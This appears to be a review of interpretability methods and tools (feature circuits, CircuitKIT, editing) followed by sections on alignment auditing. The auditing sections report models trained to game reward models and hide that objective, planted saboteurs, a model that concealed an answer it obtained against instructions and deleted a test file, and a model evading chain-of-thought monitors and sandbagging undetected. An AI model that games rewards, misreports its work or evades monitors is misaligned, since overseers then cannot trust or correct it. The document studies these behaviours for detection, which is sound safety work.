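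### Removing features that a person judges irrelevant

Removing a behaviour automatically requires examples of it. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for cases where no such examples exist because the unwanted signal always occurs with the wanted one. The method relies on a person interpreting the circuit, so it builds circuits from features instead of heads or neurons.

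"Sparse Feature Circuits" trained sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The nodes of a circuit are the features these autoencoders learn, together with error nodes for whatever the autoencoders miss. The method uses integrated gradients to give nodes and edges attribution scores, and keeps those above a threshold. On subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. The comparison favours features somewhat, because one error node can contain a lot of information. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely damaged the model.

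SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) is an editing method in which a researcher finds the feature circuit of a classifier built on a language model, inspects what each feature responds to, and ablates those unrelated to the intended task. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks (2026)*, a review, gives the example of removing feminine-pronoun detectors from a profession classifier.

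Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on a classifier that distinguishes professors from nurses. Gender predicted profession perfectly in its training data, so the classifier could fit the labels using either signal. They then tested it on balanced data, where the predictions of a classifier that ignores gender should match gender about 50% of the time. The "worst group" is the one with the lowest accuracy among male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

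| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Features chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

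The concept bottleneck is a baseline that classifies each text by how closely it matches a list of chosen concepts. The methods in the last three rows use balanced labels. SHIFT doesn't need these labels, yet with retraining it came close to the classifier trained on balanced data. The gender features seem to have been separate enough from the profession features for a person to remove only the gender ones. Ablating neurons worked much less well, even when balanced data was used to choose them.

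Gender is an easy case for SHIFT because most people would recognise its features and agree that they are irrelevant to the task. A feature for hospitals might be a legitimate clue that someone is a nurse, or a sign that the classifier will fail on nurses who work elsewhere, and a person couldn't tell which from its label. SHIFT also can't remove a signal that the autoencoders have left in an error node, because there is no feature for the person to judge.

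## General libraries, and CircuitKIT's test of whether circuits help when models are changed

The editing methods above come from separate projects, each with its own code and tests, so it is hard to tell whether an edit worked because it targeted a particular circuit or would have worked almost anywhere in the model. To find out, researchers need libraries that can intervene on many models, and a common format that lets any method for changing a model use circuits found by any search method.

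### Patching one head in three libraries

TransformerLens gives names to the intermediate results in a transformer, such as the outputs of the heads in each layer. At each named place, called a hook, the user can read or replace the value as the model runs. Take head 9.6, one of the name-movers in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit. To patch it, a user would:

1. Run the corrupt prompt with `run_with_cache`, which stores the activations under their names.
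2. Write a short function that receives the outputs of all the heads in layer 9 and overwrites those of head 6 with the stored values.
3. Run the clean prompt with `run_with_hooks`, giving it this function and the name of the hook, `blocks.9.attn.hook_z`.
4. Compare the logit difference with that of an ordinary run.

TransformerLens used to run its own rewritten version of every model, so new architectures took a lot of work to add. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) describes the April 2026 release, which introduced TransformerBridge, a class that keeps the model's original Hugging Face code and attaches hooks through a small adapter. It supported 48 architectures and about 9,000 models at release, while version 2.0 started with roughly two dozen model families. The old loading class still works, but the maintainers plan to remove it in the next major version. At release, TransformerBridge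 had no settled way to spread a model over several graphics processors.

Moving to the new version can change experimental results. The old class adjusted a model's weights on loading, while the new one does so only if the user turns on a compatibility mode. According to TransformerLens's migration guide, one of the adjustments in that mode folds in the value biases, which moves a constant that each head adds on every input into the output bias of the whole layer. This doesn't change the intact model's behavior, but it does change the effect of zero ablation. Suppose a head's output has a constant part of 1 and a part of 2 that depends on the input. Setting the head to zero removes 3 with the original weights, but only 2 with the adjusted weights, because the constant is now in the layer's bias. Mean and resample ablation avoid the problem because they preserve the constant with either set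 of weights.

*NNsight and NDIF* (2024) presents a library that works directly with a model's original modules. The user writes the intervention as Python code inside a special block, and NNsight defers that code until the model runs. In the original GPT-2 code, a layer's heads have no separate names. Their outputs lie side by side in the vector that enters the layer's output projection, with 64 numbers per head. Patching head 9.6 therefore means overwriting numbers 384 to 447 of that vector, counting from zero. Because the intervention code is separate from the model, the user can also send it to NDIF, the National Deep Inference Fabric, which runs large open-weight models on its own hardware. A researcher can then patch a head in a model too large for their own computer, provided NDIF hosts it.

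In *pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), the user describes the intervention in a configuration instead of writing a function. To swap the output of head 9.6, the configuration would specify the layer, the type of activation (head outputs), the head's number and the swap operation. The user then supplies the two prompts. The library also allows interventions with trainable parameters. A researcher could train one to find the direction in a head's output that carries the name, instead of swapping the whole output. Users can share the modified models.

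### What CircuitKIT adds

With all three libraries, the user has to decide which heads to patch, how to test the resulting circuit and what to do with it. CircuitKIT, which Seth and colleagues at Lexsi Labs released in July 2026, covers these steps. It builds on version 2 of TransformerLens, and support for version 3 is planned.

CircuitKIT is built around a score file, which records the model, the task, the search method and its settings, whether the units are components or neurons, and a score for each unit. Every search method writes this file and every later step reads it, so a user can switch methods by changing one name. The scores rank the units, and the user decides how many to keep. In most of their tests, Seth and colleagues discard the lowest-scoring 30%, which leaves 371 of the 528 heads and MLP blocks in Llama-3.2-1B. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits with 1–2% of a model's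 edges. The units differ, but calling 70% of a model's components a "circuit" makes a much weaker claim about where a function is located.

CircuitKIT has thirteen search methods, ten of which are variants of edge attribution patching (EAP). The others are ACDC, IBCircuit and CD-T. Seth and colleagues have tested six methods on several model families and the remaining seven only on the indirect-object task in GPT-2.

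EAP and ACDC need pairs of clean and corrupt prompts, which few ordinary datasets contain. A CircuitKIT user can write templates such as "The capital of {country} is", and the program fills them in from the columns of a spreadsheet. It can also make the corrupt prompts, for example by replacing a named person with another or by swapping who did what to whom. EAP subtracts activations position by position, so both prompts in a pair must have the same number of tokens, and by default CircuitKIT drops pairs that don't. Before searching for a circuit, it can check whether the dataset is suitable, for instance whether the model usually answers correctly and whether each answer is a single token.

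CircuitKIT can pass the scores to seven kinds of application: pruning, quantisation, selective fine-tuning, fact editing, steering, repairing a pruned model with LoRA, and detecting likely hallucinations. Seth and colleagues report experiments on the first three.

The code is public, but its licence is not open-source. It allows free use for research, evaluation, education and audits, and forbids commercial exploitation and uses that weaken the safety behaviour of deployed models. A company that sells audits would need to find out whether its work counts as a permitted audit or as commercial exploitation.

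### Two searches that need no corrupt prompts

Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, replace corrupt activations with noise. Each head's output $h_i$ becomes

$$\hat{h}_i = \lambda_i h_i + (1 - \lambda_i)\,\epsilon_i$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is random noise with the same mean and variance as the head's outputs on a batch of prompts. The gate $\lambda_i$ lies between 0 and 1. Training adjusts all the gates together to keep the model's output close to the original while letting through as little information as possible. The heads that end up with the least noise form the circuit, and the same method works for edges.

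Like mean ablation, IBCircuit can leave out heads that do the same thing on every prompt, because the noise has the same average as the head's real output. In Bian and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 small, IBCircuit recovered the hand-traced heads for the indirect-object task better than ACDC, attribution patching or subnetwork probing. ACDC did better on the year-comparison task, perhaps because that task has many right answers.

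Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, use neither gradients nor training. Their method, CD-T, splits a head's output into a relevant part $\beta$, which is its departure from the head's average, and an irrelevant part $\gamma$, which is the average itself. It then carries both parts forward through the model. At a linear step with weights $W$ and bias $b$, the relevant part becomes

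$$\beta' = W\beta + \frac{|W\beta|}{|W\beta| + |W\gamma|}\,b$$

and $\gamma'$ follows the same rule with the roles exchanged. With $W = 2$, $b = 1$, $\beta = 3$ and $\gamma = 1$, the relevant part becomes 6 + 0.75 = 6.75 and the irrelevant part becomes 2.25. They add up to 9, the step's true output. Where two activations multiply, as in attention, only the product of their relevant parts counts as relevant. The sum is always exact, but this division is a convention, and a different one could change the ranking.

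CD-T starts from the model's output, selects the heads with the largest effect on it, and repeats the process with those heads as the new targets. It measures the size of an effect and ignores its direction, which helps it find the negative name-movers that ACDC tends to miss. Hsu and colleagues ranked only attention heads. On three tasks with hand-traced circuits, CD-T scored 97% on average at distinguishing the circuit's heads from the rest, where guessing would score 50%. CD-T took seconds, while ACDC often took hours.

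### Six ways to test a circuit

Miller and colleagues found that the choice of ablation can change which circuit looks best, so CircuitKIT runs several tests instead of one.

| Test | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Patching | Gives everything outside the circuit its values from the corrupt prompt |
| Ablation | Sets everything outside the circuit to zero or to its average |
| Stability | Repeats the search on new samples of prompts and compares the circuits |
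| Robustness | Rewords the prompts, adds distracting sentences or changes the answer in other ways |
| Baselines | Compares the circuit with random units and with those that have the largest weights |
| Generalisation | Tests the circuit on a related task |

Seth and colleagues first compared the six better-tested methods on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. The reference list in this table has 15 of the 26 heads in the full circuit that Wang and colleagues traced by hand. The patching and ablation scores measure faithfulness, and the time includes both tests.

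| Method | Patching | Zero ablation | Known heads in top 15 units | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 | 66 seconds |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 | 87 seconds |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 | 140 seconds |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 | 55 minutes |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 | 63 seconds |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 | 25 seconds |

EAP-GP is a variant of EAP-IG that averages gradients along a path adapted to the model. The three EAP methods recover 60–67% of the known heads. ACDC is at a disadvantage because the test forces its results into a fixed number of components, while ACDC normally determines its own number of edges.

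CD-T has high faithfulness scores, but its top 15 units include none of the known heads. Seth and colleagues take this as a faithful circuit that differs from the published one, but the evidence for that is weak. Twelve of the 15 units are MLP blocks, which are all the MLP blocks in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues left all of these blocks switched on, so selecting them doesn't contradict their account. The reference list contains only heads, and the MLP blocks left only three places for heads, so CD-T could have matched three at most. The faithfulness scores also describe the whole selection, which is much larger than 15 units, so the known heads may rank below the top 15. When Hsu and colleagues ranked heads alone, CD-T closely matched the hand-traced circuits.

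Seth and colleagues then ran EAP-IG on two tasks in six models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Every circuit scored at least 0.91 with patching, but scores with zero ablation ranged from 0.24 to 1.00. The two tests also gave conflicting results for a circuit for refusing harmful requests. High patching scores are easier to reach when a circuit keeps 70% of the components. On the indirect-object task in Gemma-2-2B, the circuit did only 1.2 times as well as a random selection of the same size.

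The circuits' large size also makes them look more stable than they are. Circuits from different samples of prompts had an average overlap of 0.80 to 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1, but two random selections of 70% of the components would have an overlap of about 0.54.

### Pruning

A circuit could help someone shrink a model by showing which parts a task doesn't need. Seth and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They ranked the model's heads and MLP blocks in several ways, set the lowest-ranked 30% to zero and measured how much of the original 75.5% accuracy remained.

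Three of the rankings come from ordinary pruning. Taylor uses gradients to estimate how much the model's loss would change without each part. Magnitude uses the size of the weights, and Wanda also uses the size of the activations they act on. Perplexity is measured on Wikipedia text, where the original model's perplexity is 11.

| Ranking | Accuracy kept | Resulting accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
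| Taylor | 102.7% | 77.5% | 94 |
| IBCircuit | 98.6% | 74.4% | 156 |
| EAP-GP | 92.7% | 70.0% | 56 |
| EAP | 86.6% | 65.4% | 90 |
| EAP-IG | 57.1% | 43.1% | 36 |
| Random | 51.9% | 39.2% | 340,000 |
| CD-T | 50.2% | 37.9% | 1,407 |
| Magnitude | 50.1% | 37.8% | 3,335 |
| Wanda | 50.1% | 37.8% | 13,000 |

The best circuit method performed almost as well as the best pruning method. The circuit methods also varied so much in performance that it is hard to predict how well a ranking will work just from knowing that it came from a circuit.

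The percentages in the first column understate the failures, because a model that keeps half of its original accuracy here does worse than a coin flip. In BoolQ's public validation set, about 62% of the answers are yes and 38% are no, so the models at the bottom of the table probably answer "no" almost every time. A model that always said "yes" would keep about 82% of the original accuracy, only slightly less than EAP did. Part of the gap between EAP and EAP-IG could therefore reflect which answer each damaged model gives more often. EAP-IG has the lowest perplexity in the table, so it would have come first if the goal had been to preserve general language ability. But its perplexity is still more than three times that of the original model, and none of these pruned models would make a good general replacement.

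Across ten rankings, a higher patching score went with lower accuracy after pruning (rank correlation −0.78). The two measures can disagree partly because patching misses parts that behave the same way on the clean and corrupt prompts. If a head adds 5 to a later part's input on both prompts, patching gives the head a score of zero, but pruning it removes the whole 5, which the model may rely on.

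This explains why a good patching score doesn't guarantee safe pruning, but it doesn't explain why the correlation should be strongly negative. Magnitude and Wanda had high patching scores here, although they ignore the task's prompt pairs and left the model useless. The patching test may not distinguish good rankings from bad ones when so much of the model is retained. IBCircuit, however, did well on both measures.

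### Quantisation

Seth and colleagues next used the rankings to decide which parts of a model to protect when rounding its weights. They reduced most weights to 3 bits, so each could take only eight values, and kept 5% of the model at higher precision. The experiment covered nine rankings and two models.

Here the patching score had no clear relation to the accuracy that remained (a correlation of 0.23), while the ablation score did predict it (0.73). The ablation result is suggestive, but it is based on nine averages, and its p-value of 0.031 would not be significant after a standard correction for the three correlations reported.

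A poor ranking does less harm in quantisation because no part disappears. Suppose the eight allowed values run from −0.35 to 0.35 in steps of 0.1. A weight of 0.30 changes by 0.05 when rounded, but by 0.30 when pruned. Rounding also disturbs everything a part contributes, including what it does on every prompt. Zero ablation does the same, which may be why its score is the better predictor. The circuit rankings did not do significantly worse than treating all parts alike, but this does not show that they help.

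### Fine-tuning

In the last experiment, Seth and colleagues trained the Llama model on 500 BoolQ questions while allowing only 30% of its weights to change. They chose these weights either from a ranking or at random, and also trained the whole model for comparison. The random and whole-model results differ between rows because they come from different groups of runs.

| Ranking | Accuracy, ranked weights | Accuracy, random weights | Accuracy, all weights | Perplexity, ranked / random / all |
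|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBCircuit | 69.7% | 66.7% | 67.7% | 12.1 / 11.7 / 14.2 |
| Taylor | 69.0% | 66.3% | 66.3% | 11.6 / 13.9 / 20.6 |
| EAP-IG | 67.0% | 66.3% | 66.3% | 12.0 / 13.9 / 20.6 |
| EAP | 65.3% | 65.7% | 68.3% | 14.1 / 13.8 / 22.0 |

IBCircuit's lead of 3 points over random weights is nine of the 300 test questions, which could be due to chance. Over 16 combinations of ranking and model, the average difference was −0.1 points. Training only 30% of the weights protected the model's general language ability, but choosing those weights at random worked about as well as using a circuit.

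The choice of weights matters so little because training can adapt to whichever ones are available. Even 30% of a three-billion-parameter model is roughly a billion weights, and, as with the fact edits of Hase and colleagues, changes in many different places can produce the same answer. In pruning, however, the remaining weights can't adjust to make up for those removed.

BoolQ may also have been too insensitive to show a difference. The model began at 41.3% under the scoring used for this experiment, well below its 75.5% in the pruning study. Answering "yes" every time would have scored about 62%. Much of the improvement could therefore come from correcting a bias towards "no" or learning the answer format, and changing almost any large set of weights could do that. A task that requires new knowledge or a new skill might show a clearer difference between the rankings.

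### How much weight the results can bear

All three studies come from CircuitKIT's developers, who took the runs from their own larger audit, which was still under review. To their credit, they report results that don't encourage the use of circuits. They say the main patterns also appeared in Gemma-3-4B-IT and on a second task, but the correlation between patching scores and accuracy after pruning changes sign from one task to another. The −0.78 correlation therefore describes one model on one task, and a low patching score may not be a good sign when pruning a different model.

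The pruning and fine-tuning results also come from a single random seed. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports that EAP-IG's circuits change substantially with a new sample of prompts or different wording, so a second run could rank the parts differently and prune different ones. CircuitKIT has an optional seventh test that repeats the search several times and measures how much the intervention's effect varies, but Seth and colleagues have not yet reported results from it.

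## Auditing a model for hidden objectives

In nearly all the experiments described so far, the researchers knew which behaviour they wanted to explain. In an alignment audit, the auditor searches a trained model for unwanted goals or habits without knowing which, if any, it has. The auditor therefore has no pairs of clean and corrupt prompts and no task on which to measure faithfulness, and the model may have learned to deny the behaviour when asked.

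### A model trained to exploit its reward model

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, gave a model a secret objective and had four teams look for it. Developers often train language models with a reward model, which scores responses in place of human judges. If the reward model overrates some kinds of response, the language model can earn high scores without being more helpful. The secret objective was to exploit such flaws. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, later reproduced the model and describe three stages of training:

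1. The model learned from invented documents about 52 flaws in reward models, which the documents attribute to a study at Oxford. One supposed flaw is a liking for recipes that contain chocolate. Another is that reward models give very low scores to any response that admits such flaws affect its author.
2. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning taught the model to exploit most of the flaws. The researchers left five of them out of this stage.
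3. More training taught the model not to reveal the objective under questioning.

One of the five omitted flaws was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The researchers never trained the model to write such verses, but it wrote more of them as it learned to exploit the other flaws. This suggests the model had learned a general objective rather than a list of separate habits.

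Three of the four teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only prompt the model and did not find it. Because that team lacked both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show which of the two mattered, and a single failure could also be bad luck. The successful teams used unusual prompts, searches of the training data and features from sparse autoencoders.

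The model's behaviour gave clues in ordinary conversation. When asked for the best ingredient in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". Such answers didn't show why the model gave them, so auditors also prompted it in ways its last training stage had not covered. They had it write the user's next message, or continue a text that described the assistant in the third person. The first technique revealed information about the flaws in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%. The replication found that both almost always failed on its own version of the model, so a prompt that reveals one model's objective may not reveal the same objective in another.

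The training data was more explicit because its documents name the flaws. An auditor who had noticed the chocolate could search the data for it and find the explanation. Real hidden objectives may not come with such documents, particularly if they arise during reinforcement learning.

In the original audit, the evidence from internal features came partly from the training data. The autoencoder had learned its features from text that included the invented documents, so an auditor could find those documents by looking at the texts that most activated a feature. The replication instead used a ready-made autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B. One of the 20 features most active at the start of the assistant's replies also fired wherever the model exploited a flaw, for instance by adding needless decimals or recommending a film. But in the original Llama, this feature responds mainly to chemistry and other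 technical text, so its usual label would have misled an auditor. The researchers knew the objective when they picked out the feature, and they are unsure whether it would have helped a team that didn't know the objective.

### What the graph added to the features

Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on the model that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had built. One feature represents the flaws described in the invented documents. It was active on all 100 short questions and statements that the researchers gave the model as turns in a conversation with an assistant. Without the conversation format, it was active on only one of the same texts, a request for a poem. Five related features were active in 19% to 100% of the conversations and in at most 3% of the plain texts.

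The model therefore seems to represent the flaws whenever it plays the assistant. But features that are always active can't by themselves explain why the model adds a verse to a poem and advice about the police to an answer on law schools. In the attribution graphs for these two prompts, the flaw features receive most of their input from features for the conversation format. On the poetry prompt, the flaw features combine with poetry features to activate features for adding something to a finished text. On the law prompt, they combine with law features to promote advice about voting and reporting emergencies.

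The researchers then inhibited the flaw features in the model itself.

| Prompt | Response | Normal | Flaw features inhibited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a one-line poem | Extra verse about the poem | about 48% | about 12% |
| Name top law schools | Advice to call 9-1-1 | 42% | 6% |
| Name top law schools | Advice to vote | 56% | 0% |
| Best ingredient in a soup | One word | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

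The soup prompt shows most clearly what a graph can add. Inhibiting the flaw features changed the answer, so an auditor without the graph might have taken them for its main cause. The graph shows that they have only a weak effect on "chocolate", and that ordinary cooking features, such as one for herbs, have a stronger, direct effect. The model had been rewarded for mentioning chocolate in recipes, and it apparently learned to do this separately from the general objective. If a developer removed that objective, the model might still mention chocolate in recipes.

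The reported interventions don't test that second route, because they inhibit only the flaw features, which one could do without a graph. Inhibiting the cooking features would have been more informative. Lindsey and colleagues also knew the objective in advance. Their graphs help explain how a known objective affects the output, but they don't show that an auditor could have used them to discover it.

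### Internal tools against prompting

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares auditing tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Each behaviour has four models, one for each combination of how the behaviour was taught (documents that describe it or conversations that demonstrate it) and how the model was trained not to confess (a weaker or stronger method).

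An automated investigator, built on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses. A run succeeded if any of the ten described the behaviour. The investigator did 16 runs on every model with each of 13 sets of tools. In a "scaffolded" tool, another language model writes many varied prompts for the technique and returns all the results at once.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
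|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion without a chat format, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Choosing how the model's reply begins, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, not scaffolded | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated behavioural tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The benchmark includes five internal tools: sparse-autoencoder features, two kinds of steering, a method that reads a middle layer as if it were the last, and "activation oracles" (language models trained to describe activations in words). On models taught from documents and given the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference for models taught by demonstration. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the success rate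 by 3 to 4 percentage points.

Internal features sometimes helped the investigator. With chat alone, it found one model's scepticism of AI regulation in one of 16 runs. That rose to eight runs when it could also see autoencoder features, which pointed it towards AI governance, and to 15 with scaffolded text completion. When the hidden behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, none of the internal tools helped, but having the model write the user's messages revealed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

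These results favour prompting, but the comparison isn't quite even. The tools that read features and other activations processed 50 generic prompts, whereas the investigator could give the scaffolded tools a hint about what to look for. If a model shows a behaviour only to Anthropic researchers, its activations on generic prompts may not reveal it. Text completion also has an advantage on models taught from documents, because it can get them to reproduce that kind of text. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the models taught from documents and given the weaker training. The benchmark included no trained probes or circuits, so it can't show whether a circuit would do better than a probe or a prompt.

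The investigator also used its tools poorly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered unscaffolded text completion, it never tried it. One model had learned to write code that passes only the given tests, and its autoencoder features pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests. The investigator saw this but still asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool produces the right evidence but the agent doesn't reach the right conclusion. A more capable investigator might close some of this gap.

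In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already tried an automated investigator on the model with the reward-model objective. The investigator had chat, data analysis and interpretability tools, but succeeded in only 13% of runs because it tended to get stuck on its first ideas. Running many investigators in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%. Four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would include at least one success about 43% of the time, so the gain may come mostly from having more attempts.

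Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't show how often an auditor would accuse a harmless one. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models alongside three trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. A human auditor correctly identified all five within two hours, using about 2,100 test conversations that Petri generated for each model. The automated reports alone singled out only one saboteur. Individual summaries had usually noted the sabotage in the other two, but this evidence was lost when the program combined thousands of summaries. The audit used no internal tools, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide from it.

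### Internal evidence in system cards

AI developers publish system cards to report the tests they ran on a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company offered only to selected partners, has about 30 pages on the model's internals. Anthropic used features to monitor training as follows:

1. Use pairs of contrasting texts to find autoencoder features for chosen concepts, such as deception, reward hacking and awareness of being tested.
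2. Sample transcripts from training and record the highest activation of each feature.
3. Flag a transcript if this value is in the top 1% compared with a reference set.
4. Have Claude group the flagged transcripts and discard those where, for instance, the model was only reading about the concept.
5. Have people review the most worrying groups.

A feature flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts by design, so people can use a flag only to decide where to look. In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for information on how its task would be scored. Anthropic reused the procedure in its later system card for Claude Opus 4.7.

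Internal readings also helped Anthropic interpret behaviour it had already found. In one case, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, but it wrote a search that was too broad and returned the answer. It submitted that answer and widened the confidence interval to avoid suspicion. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, but features for cheating became active once the answer appeared. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the search was an accident and the concealment was deliberate. The transcript alone would have revealed the concealment, since the model wrote that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight", but it would have provided less evidence about whether the search was an accident.

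A feature's label doesn't determine what the feature does. In another case, a feature for unsafe code was active while an early version of the model searched a computer's memory for passwords and other credentials. Suppressing the feature reduced the searching, as expected. Strengthening it also reduced the searching, because the model then identified the risk and refused. An auditor who tested only one direction would have missed part of the feature's effect.

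Anthropic's most systematic measurement was of evaluation awareness, or signs that a model recognises it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when tested could pass a behavioural audit. Anthropic trained an "activation verbalizer", a version of the model that takes an activation as input and describes it in words. With this tool, Anthropic found evaluation awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns in automated audits, and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. In most of the turns that showed evaluation awareness, the model had not mentioned being tested. In about 2,700 turns of real coding work inside the company, Anthropic found seven cases of evaluation awareness.

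Anthropic then inhibited directions related to evaluation awareness in an earlier version of the model, using random directions as controls. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with misuse, but remained rarer than in the previous Claude models. The experiment is good evidence that these directions affect behaviour, though it doesn't show which parts of the model compute them.

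The methods can give different results. The model once deleted a test file after being instructed not to modify any. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned concern about a grader at roughly 10% of tokens, but the autoencoder had no feature for this. Anthropic trusts the verbalizer here and suspects that the autoencoder was too small, which is plausible because the same theme recurred. However, the verbalizer's descriptions can include false details, and a linear probe for evaluation awareness agreed with them only weakly. Anthropic did not test whether the apparent concern about grading affected what the model did.

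None of this evidence identifies a circuit. The closest step was using gradients, in some cases, to find the features that most affected an output. The listed methods do not include attribution graphs, and the different kinds of evidence support different claims.

| Evidence | What it can support | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Probe or feature reading | Information about a concept is present | Whether the model uses it |
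| Activation verbalizer | An activation probably relates to a concept | Whether the details are right |
| Steering | Changing a direction changes the output | What computes the direction, and how later parts use it |
| Circuit tested by intervention | A route contributes to the output on the prompts tested | Other prompts and other routes |

Circuits would be most useful for explaining why some kinds of misbehaviour became more common during the later stages of training, which is where Anthropic had the least success. It could not trace the increase to particular features, partly because a feature's effects changed as training went on. Searching the training data for key phrases sometimes worked better, so an outside auditor with the weights but not the data would be at a disadvantage, as in the original auditing game.

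### When written reasoning reveals less

Many audits rely on a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) reports that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over this text and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform without being caught and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. The model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

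These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, and the company reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol overall. OpenAI still concludes that auditors need methods that don't depend on the chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the model card, claims that OpenAI has no other white-box technique as a backup, although it is investing more in alternatives. Internal evidence is more valuable when a model's reasoning is less informative, but it isn't any more accurate.

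### What an auditor could certify

An auditor could certify today that a mechanism is present on particular inputs. For the law-school prompt, the auditor could report that the model recommended calling 9-1-1 or voting in 98% of sampled responses, and in 6% after the auditor inhibited a named set of features. Another auditor with the model and those features could repeat the test. The claim would cover only that prompt and that effect, and it would not establish that only those features can produce the behaviour, since other subnetworks may be able to produce it too.

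No auditor could certify that a mechanism is absent. If 2,100 independent tests reveal no sabotage, an auditor can be 95% confident that the model observably sabotages fewer than about one in 700 tests of that kind. But if the sabotage depends on a trigger that none of the tests contains, the model could still sabotage every task where the trigger appears. Looking inside the model doesn't solve this problem, because a mechanism may be inactive on all the inputs examined, and a set of learned features may lack the one that would reveal it.

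AuditBench gives a rough idea of how much reassurance a clean result provides. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden behaviour, and the auditor never accuses a harmless one. If the audit finds 58% of the behaviours, as the best tool did, the chance that a model with a clean result has one is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.42}{0.1 \times 0.42 + 0.9} \approx 4.5\%$$

The average success rate was 22.2% on the hardest group of models, which were taught by demonstration and given the stronger training against confession. At that rate, an audit that found nothing would lower the chance that a model has a hidden behaviour only from 10% to about 8%. Repeating the audit would help if the misses were random, but not if every run missed the behaviour for the same reason.
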